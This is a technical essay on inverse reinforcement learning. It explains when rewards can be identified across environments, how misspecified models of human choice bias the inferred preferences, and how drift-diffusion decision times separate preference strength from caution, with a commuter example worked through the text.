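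This matters less for prediction. Rolland and colleagues show that behaviour in the observed environments determines the best policy in a new one exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a 400-state grid where wind pushes the agent. Observing four experts, who faced different mixes of wind directions, was not enough to identify the true reward, but the inferred reward still produced the right policy under a new mix. Likewise, an observer can predict how the commuter will travel in a wetter year, but the missing number would matter if the commuter could choose between a wet city and a dry one.

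### Assuming something about the reward

An observer with only one environment can narrow down the reward by assuming that it depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can move to either of them from the same state in one step. If transitions are deterministic, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Each choice between two destinations shows how much more valuable one is than the other, so the observer can compare any two states by combining the comparisons along a chain. The result clarifies a 2018 result by Justin Fu and colleagues, whose conditions, according to Cao and colleagues, did not state the role of the actions precisely.

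The assumption can lead to badly wrong predictions. For the commuter, it would mean that waiting and walking give the same immediate reward, so she could prefer waiting only because she likes being at the stop. A reward of about 1.44 for each step that starts at the stop fits her behaviour under the old timetable perfectly. An observer who believed this explanation would predict that she waits 96% of the time after the service cut, since a rarer bus means more time at the stop. She actually waits 68% of the time, so observing her under the second timetable would reveal the mistake.

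A deadline can replace a second environment. In 2021, Kuno Kim and colleagues studied agents whose reward function stays the same until a fixed final step. As the deadline approaches, the agent has fewer future steps to consider, so changes in its behaviour help to separate immediate from future rewards. The reward may depend on the action in this setting. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions, provided that the observer knows the reward at the end and the agent's actions give it enough control over how long it spends in each state.

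Economists commonly assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which leaves only the weights to find. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates beyond its control. With 400 states and two levels of volatility, the stacked matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, so the reward was not identifiable without restrictions on its form. It became exactly identifiable once they assumed it was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment.

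Even with known features, the environment has to let the agent trade them off. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same two features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid transfers to the second, but learning in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures when the agent moves to the first.

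### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh asked how many environments an observer needs to pin down the reward if she can design them freely. They assume that the agent is a perfect optimiser with a state-only reward, and that the observer sees the agent's whole policy in each environment. She starts with a knockout tournament between states. She pairs them up and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair, so its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can hold all the pairs in a round, so about $\log_2 d$ environments are enough to find the best of $d$ states, and as many again to find the worst.

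Then, in each remaining state, she offers the agent a choice between staying there for good and a gamble between the best and worst states. She adjusts the odds to narrow down the point where the agent is indifferent. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility, applied to all states at once. Each new environment halves the uncertainty about every state, so the number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error she will accept. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the range, about 20 environments are enough. This method recovers the reward up to scale and a constant, which is the most that a perfect optimiser's behaviour can reveal.

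Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic to control an environment so completely. They also studied an observer who can only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. A greedy algorithm picked each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With a single maze, the best result was an error of more than 5.

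Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea to noisy experts and limited data. Their algorithm collects one demonstration at a time, each in an environment chosen from a fixed list. It picks the environment where the expert's policy is most sensitive to whatever the earlier demonstrations left uncertain about the reward. After a warm-up period in which it tries every environment in turn, the loss from using the learned reward in any listed environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In an environment that isn't on the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations it collects, because the listed environments may not reveal the relevant part of the reward.

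In a test with 100 mazes, the learner did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The guarantee did not cover this version of the learner because it skipped the warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. Choosing between environments brought no benefit when they all revealed the same things about the reward.

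### Limited data

Even when the equations have a unique solution, a small measurement error can make the inferred costs badly wrong. Suppose the bus company cuts the chance of a bus from 50% to 49% instead of to 25%. This passes the rank test, but the commuter's rate of walking rises only from 20.3% to 20.6%. An observer who overestimates the new rate by one percentage point, at 21.6%, would infer costs of about 3.3 for waiting and 7.2 for walking, instead of 1 and 3. After the cut to 25%, the same error changes the inferred costs only to 1.06 and 3.11.

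*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where two environments pass the rank test but barely pin the reward down. In both, an agent gets a reward for being in one of two states but has almost no influence over where it goes. A reward with the opposite sign fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. An agent trained on this reversed reward does badly in a new environment where it can control its movements.

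They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment has a set of reward changes that it cannot reveal, which forms a flat surface in the space of all rewards. The surfaces for two environments always share one direction, the addition of a constant. The angle $\theta$ measures how far apart they are otherwise, and is zero exactly when the rank test fails. If both experts' behaviour is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss from using that reward in any environment is at most

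$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the form of the agent's noise and the size of the problem. Halving a small angle therefore makes the bound about four times as large. The constants are daunting. For an entropy-regularised agent with two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no larger than the temperature, the exponential terms alone multiply $\hat\varepsilon$ by about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case. In their simulations on a windy grid, with between a thousand and a million demonstrations per expert, rewards transferred better when the two experts faced strong winds from different directions, which made the angle larger.

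They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment works nearly as well in a sufficiently similar one. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that even the slightest change can make a learned reward worthless, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards in advance. That limit rules out a commuter who cares a thousand times more about one bus than about five minutes of waiting.

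The observer may also know the environments only approximately. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make a pair of environments pass the rank test when the true pair would fail. Rolland and colleagues propose a safer test that requires the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix, which measures how far the pair is from failing, to exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each transition matrix. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about $2.5\epsilon$.

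Other researchers accept that the reward will remain ambiguous and work with the feasible set, which is all the rewards that fit the behaviour. Alberto Metelli and colleagues characterised this set in 2021. According to Villin and colleagues, Filippo Lazzati and Metelli have since developed ways to select a reward that is robust to uncertainty about which reward in the set is true. In 2026, Guang-Yuan Hao and colleagues derived guarantees for moving from one environment to a particular new one, provided the original data cover the situations the agent will meet there. Moving to a particular environment is often a more sensible goal than full identification, since an observer usually has some idea of where she will use the reward.

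### Would this work with people?

The experts in all these experiments were computer programs that chose exactly as the theory assumes. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow this idealised model. Their results also hold for a wider family of noisy agents, but they do not establish whether any of these agents describes real behaviour better.

A small, repetitive task seems to need a manageable amount of data. An experimenter could turn the bus stop into a computer game and collect 100 choices under each timetable. If a player chose as the model assumes, the inferred penalty for walking (true value 3) would have a standard error of about 0.9, and the inferred penalty for waiting (true value 1) about 0.4, which is imprecise but informative. With the small cut from 50% to 49%, even 10,000 choices under each timetable would leave a standard error of about 2.5 for walking.

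It is harder to make sure that only the environment changes. The player has to notice the new odds and adjust to them, because someone who keeps waiting out of habit would look like someone who hates walking. Her rewards also have to stay the same, but a real commuter might start to resent waiting once she blames the bus company. Comparing two people avoids the problem of habit but requires them to have the same rewards, which is hard to justify if the aim is to learn what a particular person wants.

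An experimenter can't change someone's discount factor, but can get a similar effect by ending the game at random after each step with a known probability, which makes later rewards less likely. A fixed deadline would also be easy to arrange.

Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person outside the laboratory as circumstances change, which they consider especially promising in economics and finance. A commuter whose timetable changes several times provides such data, but someone choosing a career or deciding whether to have an operation does not. She chooses once, in one set of circumstances, and the observer cannot estimate any probabilities from a single choice.

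## What if the model of how a person chooses is wrong?

Suppose the commuter waits for the bus every evening because she believes it has a 90% chance of coming in any five minutes, when the true chance is 50%. Her reward is −2 for each five minutes of waiting and −3 for walking. She calculates that waiting is worth −2.20, so she waits, but it is actually worth −3.64, so she should walk. An observer who knows her reward for walking, and assumes that she knows the odds, concludes that her reward for five minutes of waiting is at least −1.65. An assistant that relied on this conclusion would tell her to keep waiting.

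The identification results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. With people, the observer has to work that out too.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between reward and behaviour a planner. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill, mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and wants to recover $R$. Without assumptions about $p$ this is hopeless, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy. Here are four explanations of a commuter who always waits:

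| Planner | Reward for waiting | Reward for walking |
|---|---|---|
| Aims for the highest total reward | −1 | −3 |
| Aims for the lowest total reward | 1 | 3 |
| Aims for the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Waits, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

A person who chooses not to walk may be rational, or she may love walking and reliably do what she likes least. She may want only to do exactly what she does, or she may have no preferences at all.

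Watching a commuter in more environments doesn't determine her rewards. If the bus company cuts the service, a rational commuter will start walking, and so will a perverse one who has the opposite rewards and acts to minimise them. A planner that ignores rewards can also fit this behaviour by prescribing waiting under one timetable and walking under another. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They also apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

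### Why simplicity does not settle it

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Running a planner on a reward produces a policy, so a planner and reward that explain the behaviour can't together be much simpler than the policy itself. The explanations "she follows this policy and wants nothing" and "she wants to follow this policy" are each only a few symbols longer than the policy, so they are among the simplest available.

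They conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex, because it would have to specify which of a person's habits are biases and how strong each one is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The policy includes this behaviour but does not label it a mistake. What people consider rational also varies between cultures, and some people change their minds when they hear an argument.

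This part of the case is open to doubt, because the true explanation could be complex without a shorter one existing. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest program for it might well describe someone who pursues goals with limited abilities.

The reversed reward is a harder problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes two minus signs, so the original and reversed explanations are about equally complex. Even if the version without minus signs is slightly shorter, it is unclear which version that is. An engineer can write the same program to maximise a reward or to minimise a cost, and the observer is still trying to find out whether the number stands for something good or bad.

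### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these. People use them whenever they decide that a friend has made a mistake, and different people often agree. Assuming that the commuter is at least trying to do what she prefers rules out the reversed reward.

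Knowing about particular biases also helps an observer infer what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who attributes the delay to a weakness for short-term pleasures might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant that believed this could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

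Limited attention creates the same difficulty. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests whether inverse reinforcement learning that ignores limited attention can still fit the behaviour of simulated agents in a task with cones, parked cars and ice patches. To make a fit more likely, the researchers let the method infer a bonus for visiting ice. A good fit would then describe an agent as liking ice when it had failed to notice it.

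A bias can even make rewards easier to infer if the observer understands it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, a rational agent avoids a hole no matter which of two rewards is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. They trained a neural network on the behaviour of simulated agents with various biases, so that it would take a map and a reward function and return a policy. In one version, they first trained the network on tasks with known rewards, then froze it and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in new tasks. Known rewards let researchers detect the reversed explanation, because an agent that minimises reward would do the wrong thing in those tasks. Another version used no known rewards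 and started by assuming that people are close to optimal.

Learning a model of how people plan could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. The method also requires people to plan in the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. Even using known rewards requires some normative assumptions. For example, an experimenter can pay players for each point they score, but has to assume that the players want the money.

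### Which errors are harmless

An observer who accepts that people roughly pursue their goals will still have a somewhat wrong model of how they do so. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in this model do no harm when data are unlimited.

An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent will correctly identify the best policy if the person tries every action sometimes and chooses the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. But to rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the temperature. The same limit applies to the entropy-regularised model. The model of a perfect optimiser allows no error at all.

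Even mistaking an entropy-regularised agent for a Boltzmann-rational one can lead an observer to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the commuter's reward is −1.7 for waiting and −3 for walking. Walking is then slightly better than waiting now and walking later if the bus doesn't come, which is worth −3.05. If she is entropy-regularised with a temperature of 1, she still waits 59% of the time, because waiting leaves her another choice if the bus doesn't come. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that waiting is better. The mistake does little harm here, since always waiting is worth −3.09, only 0.09 less than walking.

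People may also break an assumption that both models share. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the Boltzmann formula from a few axioms, including one that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. That axiom is reasonable when the options are unrelated. But suppose a commuter takes the bus and walks equally often, and then the bus company paints half its buses blue. She will presumably still walk half the time and take each colour of bus a quarter of the time. An observer who treats the colours as separate options would infer that her reward for walking is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than for either bus, although she is indifferent.

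### Small errors with large effects

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational commuter gets a reward of −55 for waiting and −101 for walking, so always waiting is worth −100. With a temperature of 1, she waits 73% of the time. The observer knows the reward for walking but uses a discount factor of 0.88 instead of 0.9. To explain her choices, the observer has to infer a reward of −56 for waiting. At her real discount factor, that reward would make always waiting worth about −101.8, so the observer's reward function favours walking. An observer who puts the chance of a bus at 51% instead of 50% makes the same mistake.

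Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the transition probabilities, however small, can make the inferred rewards very different from the true ones, and so can any error in the discount factor if actions influence what happens next. On their scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can exceed any value below 0.5, which they regard as very large. The scale leaves out whatever all policies have in common, such as the roughly 100 that this commuter loses either way. She would lose only 1 more by following the bad advice, but that 1 is the entire difference between her options.

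Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They show that, when actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still have a reward far from the inferred one. But their example requires the person's departures from the model to occur at precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

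Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward's parameters $\theta$, with curvature at least $c$. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns them towards vanilla. Under this assumption, the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

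Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\pi^*$ is the person's policy, and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the model predicts for that reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies differ, averaged over the states the person visits. Hong and colleagues also prove that this divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

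Hong and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's, because it assumes that behaviour would identify the reward if the model were right. Their curvature condition fails whenever two rewards explain the behaviour equally well. Their guarantee is also loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, it allows an average divergence of 3.6. Under a model that far off, an action the person always takes could have a probability of less than 3%.

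In their experiments, more accurate models of how people choose did lead to more accurate inferred rewards. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the researchers used their play to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The more of this behaviour the researchers built into the assumed model, the more accurate the inferred location became. This is encouraging, but the location was a single number, which left little room for the ambiguities that arise in larger problems.

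Errors can also come from the data. A commuter who waits 50.5% of the time slightly prefers waiting, but an observer who estimates 49.5% would infer the opposite. Skalse and Abate show that no continuous behavioural model is robust to arbitrarily small errors in the policy. Their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, so they suggest restricting the rewards the observer considers, for example by setting a minimum size.

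### Preferences that reverse over time

All these models assume exponential discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with weight $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of $30$. With $k = 1$, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ in advance, so she wants to join. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

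A resolute agent joins and sticks to her plan, while a naive one joins and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would go home and never joins, so she looks just like someone who doesn't care about fitness.

The reward remains ambiguous even if the observer knows how she discounts and that she is naive. Suppose her rewards are 14 for joining, −46 for exercising and −30 for going home from the gym, while the later benefit is still 30. Joining is again worth 1 in advance ($14 - 46/2 + 30/3$), and at the gym, going home is again better than exercising by 1. A naive agent with Boltzmann-type noise therefore behaves identically under both sets of rewards. But an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 would join and exercise under the original rewards, where that plan is worth 8.9, and stay at home under the alternative rewards, where it is worth −3.1.

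Skalse and Abate prove that every reward function has such a counterpart in nearly any environment that ends within a fixed number of steps. The exception is when both ways of discounting give the next step the same weight. An observer can still predict what the naive agent will do in the same environment. But an assistant helping her act consistently needs to know whether she should join, and it could not learn this even from unlimited observations of her behaviour there.

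### Misjudging how noisy people are

Villin and colleagues note that if the observer has plenty of data and the person's temperature is constant, assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward. The best policy stays the same, but an observer who assumes too little noise will underestimate preference strength and draw wrong conclusions when comparing a careless person with a careful one.

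With little data, assuming too little noise in a person's choices is more dangerous than assuming too much. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain why in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Suppose someone picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1. The probability of this is 27% at a temperature (noise level) of 1, but only 0.005% at a temperature of 0.1. An observer who assumes the lower temperature may therefore reject the true reward after a single mistake. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any assumed temperature.

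Ghosal and colleagues estimated the temperature by asking for five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. In simulations, this improved the inferred rewards even for some people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness. It did not help with people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. In a study with seven participants, it improved inference from demonstrations, which participants gave using controls made slippery on purpose. It made little difference to inference from comparisons, because participants made almost no mistakes in them.

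Noise that varies from one choice to the next is harder to handle. Suppose annotators choose answer A over B 88% of the time and C over D 73% of the time. At a constant temperature of 1, the differences in utility are about 2 and 1. But if C and D are long and hard to compare, the temperature for that pair might be 2, which would make both differences about 2. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes setting the temperature separately for each comparison, according to how reliable the annotators' choice is likely to be. This requires evidence of reliability other than the choice itself.

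People also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy is fixed and infers the reward of someone who is still learning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, arguing that no utility function fully captures human motivation and that models should represent people's reasons for acting.

### Extra signals need models too

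Decision times might show which choices were hard, but the observer needs to know how preference strength affects them. An annotator who takes eight seconds may be torn between the answers, or may just be cautious or a slow reader. Other kinds of feedback also require assumptions about how people choose. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds, and for each the observer has to specify what the person could have chosen and how each possible choice relates to behaviour. A rating, for instance, is a choice of a number on a scale, and a correction is a choice among possible changes.

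Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to decision times. A planner could return a time along with each choice, and one whose output doesn't depend on rewards could reproduce any times the observer records. The times are evidence about rewards only if the observer assumes some link between the two, such as that people decide faster when the options differ more in reward. The observer doesn't need to know the link's exact form. Experimenters can check the link in tasks where they set the rewards themselves, provided that participants want what they are paid.

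## How can choice speed show what choices hide?

The drift-diffusion model is a standard account in psychology of how preference strength affects decision times. It treats a decision as a build-up of noisy evidence and predicts both which option a person picks and how long she takes. If the model is right, decision times show two things that choices alone leave undetermined, even when someone is choosing between just two options.

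### What choices leave out

One familiar gap is that choices alone don't separate preference strength from noise. An annotator who picks answer A over answer B 98.2% of the time could have a utility difference of 4 at a temperature of 1, or a difference of 2 at a temperature of 0.5.

This also causes problems in psychology experiments. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* (van Maanen and Miletić, 2020) discusses studies in which people learn by trial and error which options earn the most points. Researchers usually estimate a temperature for each participant and assume that 100 points are worth the same to everyone. But someone who cares twice as much about points makes the same choices as someone who is half as noisy, so the estimated temperature partly measures how much people want the points.

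The other gap appears when a preference is strong, because the person then nearly always makes the same choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, a utility difference of 4 gives a 98.2% chance of picking the better option, and a difference of 8 gives 99.97%. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5, an observer needs about 20 choices if the true difference is 1, about 230 if it is 4, and about 12,000 if it is 8. With a difference of 4, the person has a one in six chance of picking the better option 100 times in a row, and the best-fitting difference is then infinite.

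*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop that shows customers one product at a time to buy or skip. Most customers skip almost everything, so the shop learns little about how much they dislike each product. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis prove in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) that, in reward learning, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

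This hardly matters for predicting the next choice between the same options, but it does for predicting choices between gambles.

### How the drift-diffusion model works

*The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026) traces the model to statistics. In 1945, Abraham Wald published an efficient procedure for deciding between two hypotheses from noisy data, and cognitive scientists later applied it to human choices and response times. Roger Ratcliff's 1978 version made it a common tool in psychology.

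An annotator comparing two answers, A and B, first spends some time reading them. This is part of the non-decision time, which also includes the time it takes to click. She then weighs the answers, keeping a running total of the evidence in favour of A that starts at zero. The total rises when she notices a clear explanation in A and falls when she notices a mistake in it. Strzalecki (2023) points out in *Sequential Evidence Accumulation* that evidence can also come from within, for example when someone choosing lunch tries to remember how a dish tasted.

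After $t$ seconds of weighing, the total is

$$E(t) = \Delta u \cdot t + B(t).$$

Here $\Delta u = u_A - u_B$ is the utility difference, which sets the drift, the average speed at which evidence accumulates. $B(t)$ is standard Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time whose variance after $t$ seconds is $t$. If $\Delta u = 2$, the total rises by an average of 0.02 in a hundredth of a second, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the total rises in only 58% of such intervals. Over a whole second, the drift adds 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the total usually rises.

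The annotator picks A when the total reaches a boundary at $a$, and B when it reaches $-a$. The boundary measures her caution. If she sets it higher, she needs more evidence, so she decides more slowly and makes fewer mistakes. Her response time is the decision time plus the non-decision time.

The chance that she picks A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2a\,\Delta u)},$$

and her mean decision time is

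$$\mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{\Delta u}\tanh(a\,\Delta u),$$

or $a^2$ if she is indifferent. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The formula for the mean time is an example of a chronometric function, a rule that turns the size of a utility difference into a time.

The formula for choices is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a temperature of $1/(2a)$. Here the noise depends partly on how much evidence the person demands, whereas the Boltzmann model takes the noise as given. Choices alone reveal only the product of her caution and the utility difference.

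### Where the formulas come from

Both formulas follow from averages at the moment of decision. For the choice probability $p$, consider the quantity $\exp(-2\Delta u\,E(t))$. It starts at 1, and its average stays at 1, because the drift pulls it down exactly as much as the noise pushes its average up. When the annotator decides, it equals $\exp(-2a\,\Delta u)$ if she picks A and $\exp(2a\,\Delta u)$ if she picks B. Therefore

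$$p\,e^{-2a\Delta u} + (1-p)\,e^{2a\Delta u} = 1,$$

and solving for $p$ gives the formula above.

For the decision time, code a choice of A as $c = 1$ and a choice of B as $c = -1$. At the moment of decision, the total is always $a$ times $c$, so on average it is $a\,\mathbb{E}[c]$. The noise averages out to zero, so the average total must also equal the drift multiplied by the mean decision time. Setting the two equal gives

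$$a\,\mathbb{E}[c] = \Delta u\,\mathbb{E}[t], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = \frac{\Delta u}{a}.$$

The mean choice divided by the mean decision time equals the utility difference divided by the boundary. The choice formula implies that $\mathbb{E}[c] = 2p - 1 = \tanh(a\,\Delta u)$, so the formula for the mean time follows.

Some people lean towards one option before they look at either, perhaps because they picked the left-hand answer last time, so their evidence does not start at zero. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) prove in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that the identity still holds if the starting point varies at random around zero, although the full distribution of choices and times becomes much more complicated.

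### Telling caution from preference

The table shows three annotators who all prefer A. Times are in seconds.

| Boundary $a$ | Utility difference $\Delta u$ | Chance of picking A | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.9997 | 0.999 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 1.93 | 0.5 |

Raising the difference from 2 to 4 at the same level of caution barely changes the choices, because they are already nearly unanimous, but cuts the mean decision time almost in half. For strong preferences, the mean time is close to $a/\Delta u$, so it keeps falling as the difference grows, even when almost no lapses remain.

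The annotator with a difference of 2 and a boundary of 1 makes the same choices as the one with a difference of 1 and a boundary of 2, because the first has a preference twice as strong and the second is twice as careful. We can distinguish them by speed, since the more careful annotator takes four times as long.

An observer can work backwards from these averages. The choice frequencies give the product, because half the log-odds of picking A is

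$$m = \tfrac12 \log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,\Delta u.$$

The mean choice divided by the mean time gives the ratio $r = \Delta u/a$. Multiplying the two removes the boundary, and dividing them removes the utility difference:

$$|\Delta u| = \sqrt{m\,r}, \qquad a = \sqrt{m/r}.$$

A log-odds of 4 gives $m = 2$. With a mean time of 0.48 seconds, $r$ is 2, so the difference is 2 and the boundary is 1. With a mean time of 1.93 seconds, $r$ is 0.5, so the difference is 1 and the boundary is 2.

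The ratio is often sufficient. If someone is equally cautious in all her choices, it shows how strong her preferences are relative to one another. Echenique and colleagues note that the ratio is also enough to predict which option a person will pick, but that predicting how long she will take requires knowing the boundary separately. Later estimators of reward functions build on the same ratio.

The differences should also add up across pairs. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 2, then A should be better than C by 3. Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, build this requirement into a method that recovers the utility of every option, up to a constant, from choice frequencies and mean times. They tested it on data from people who had learned that six Japanese characters paid out with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. The recovered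 utilities rose roughly linearly with these probabilities, which the method was not given. However, people chose between two high-paying characters faster than the model predicted.

The observer has to subtract the non-decision time first. Suppose looking and clicking added 0.3 seconds to each decision in the first two rows of the table, and the observer counted this as decision time. The ratios would be 1.23 and 1.82 instead of 2 and 4, so the stronger preference would seem only about 1.5 times as strong as the weaker one. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the non-decision time as constant when people compare images, but that with text it may depend on what people have to read.

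### How much the times add

If the observer knows the boundary, she can calculate how precisely a given number of decisions would reveal the utility difference. Each choice on its own contributes $a^2(1-\tanh^2(a\,\Delta u))$ units of information, and each choice with its decision time contributes $\mathbb{E}[t]$. The standard error is one over the square root of the total. For 100 decisions with a boundary of 1, this gives:

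| True utility difference | Standard error from choices | Standard error from choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.20 |

When a preference is weak, response times add almost nothing, because the choices already vary enough to show how weak it is. When it is strong, such as a difference of 4, choices alone are nearly useless, but choices and times together give a good estimate. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* also finds that response times help mainly for pairs where the preference is strong.

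A single decision time is much less precise, but it can still be informative. With a boundary of 1, a decision that takes one second is about 110 times as likely with a utility difference of 0.5 as with a difference of 4. A decision that takes a fifth of a second is more likely with the larger difference, but only by a factor of about 5. A slow choice therefore nearly rules out a strong preference, while a quick one is only modest evidence for it, because someone who is close to indifferent can also reach a boundary quickly by chance.

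Decision time does not help an observer judge whether a particular choice was a mistake, though. In this model, choice and decision time are independent for a given difference and boundary. If an annotator repeatedly compares the same two answers, her quick choices are right as often as her slow ones.

### Each person's own unit

There is one quantity that even unlimited choices and times do not reveal. The formulas so far fixed the strength of the noise at 1, but nothing guarantees that it is the same for everyone. If the noise has strength $\sigma$, the total evidence is $\Delta u \cdot t + \sigma B(t)$, and the formulas become

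$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2a\,\Delta u/\sigma^2)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{\Delta u}\tanh\!\left(\frac{a\,\Delta u}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Doubling the utility difference, the boundary and the noise together doesn't change the full distribution of choices and times. As Krajbich explains, the unit of evidence is arbitrary, so researchers have to fix one of the three numbers. They usually fix the noise, though not always at the same value. For example, Berlinghieri and colleagues set it to $\sqrt2$, which removes the factor of 2 from the choice formula without changing the model.

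An observer therefore recovers $\Delta u/\sigma$, the utility difference in units of the person's own noise. Decision times can distinguish a strong preference from caution, but not from low noise. The observer can still compare one person's preferences with each other, as long as her noise stays the same from pair to pair. But the limitation is a problem when deciding whether one annotator cares more than another, because an annotator with a difference of 2, a boundary of 1 and noise of 1 behaves exactly like one with a difference of 4, a boundary of 2 and noise of 2.

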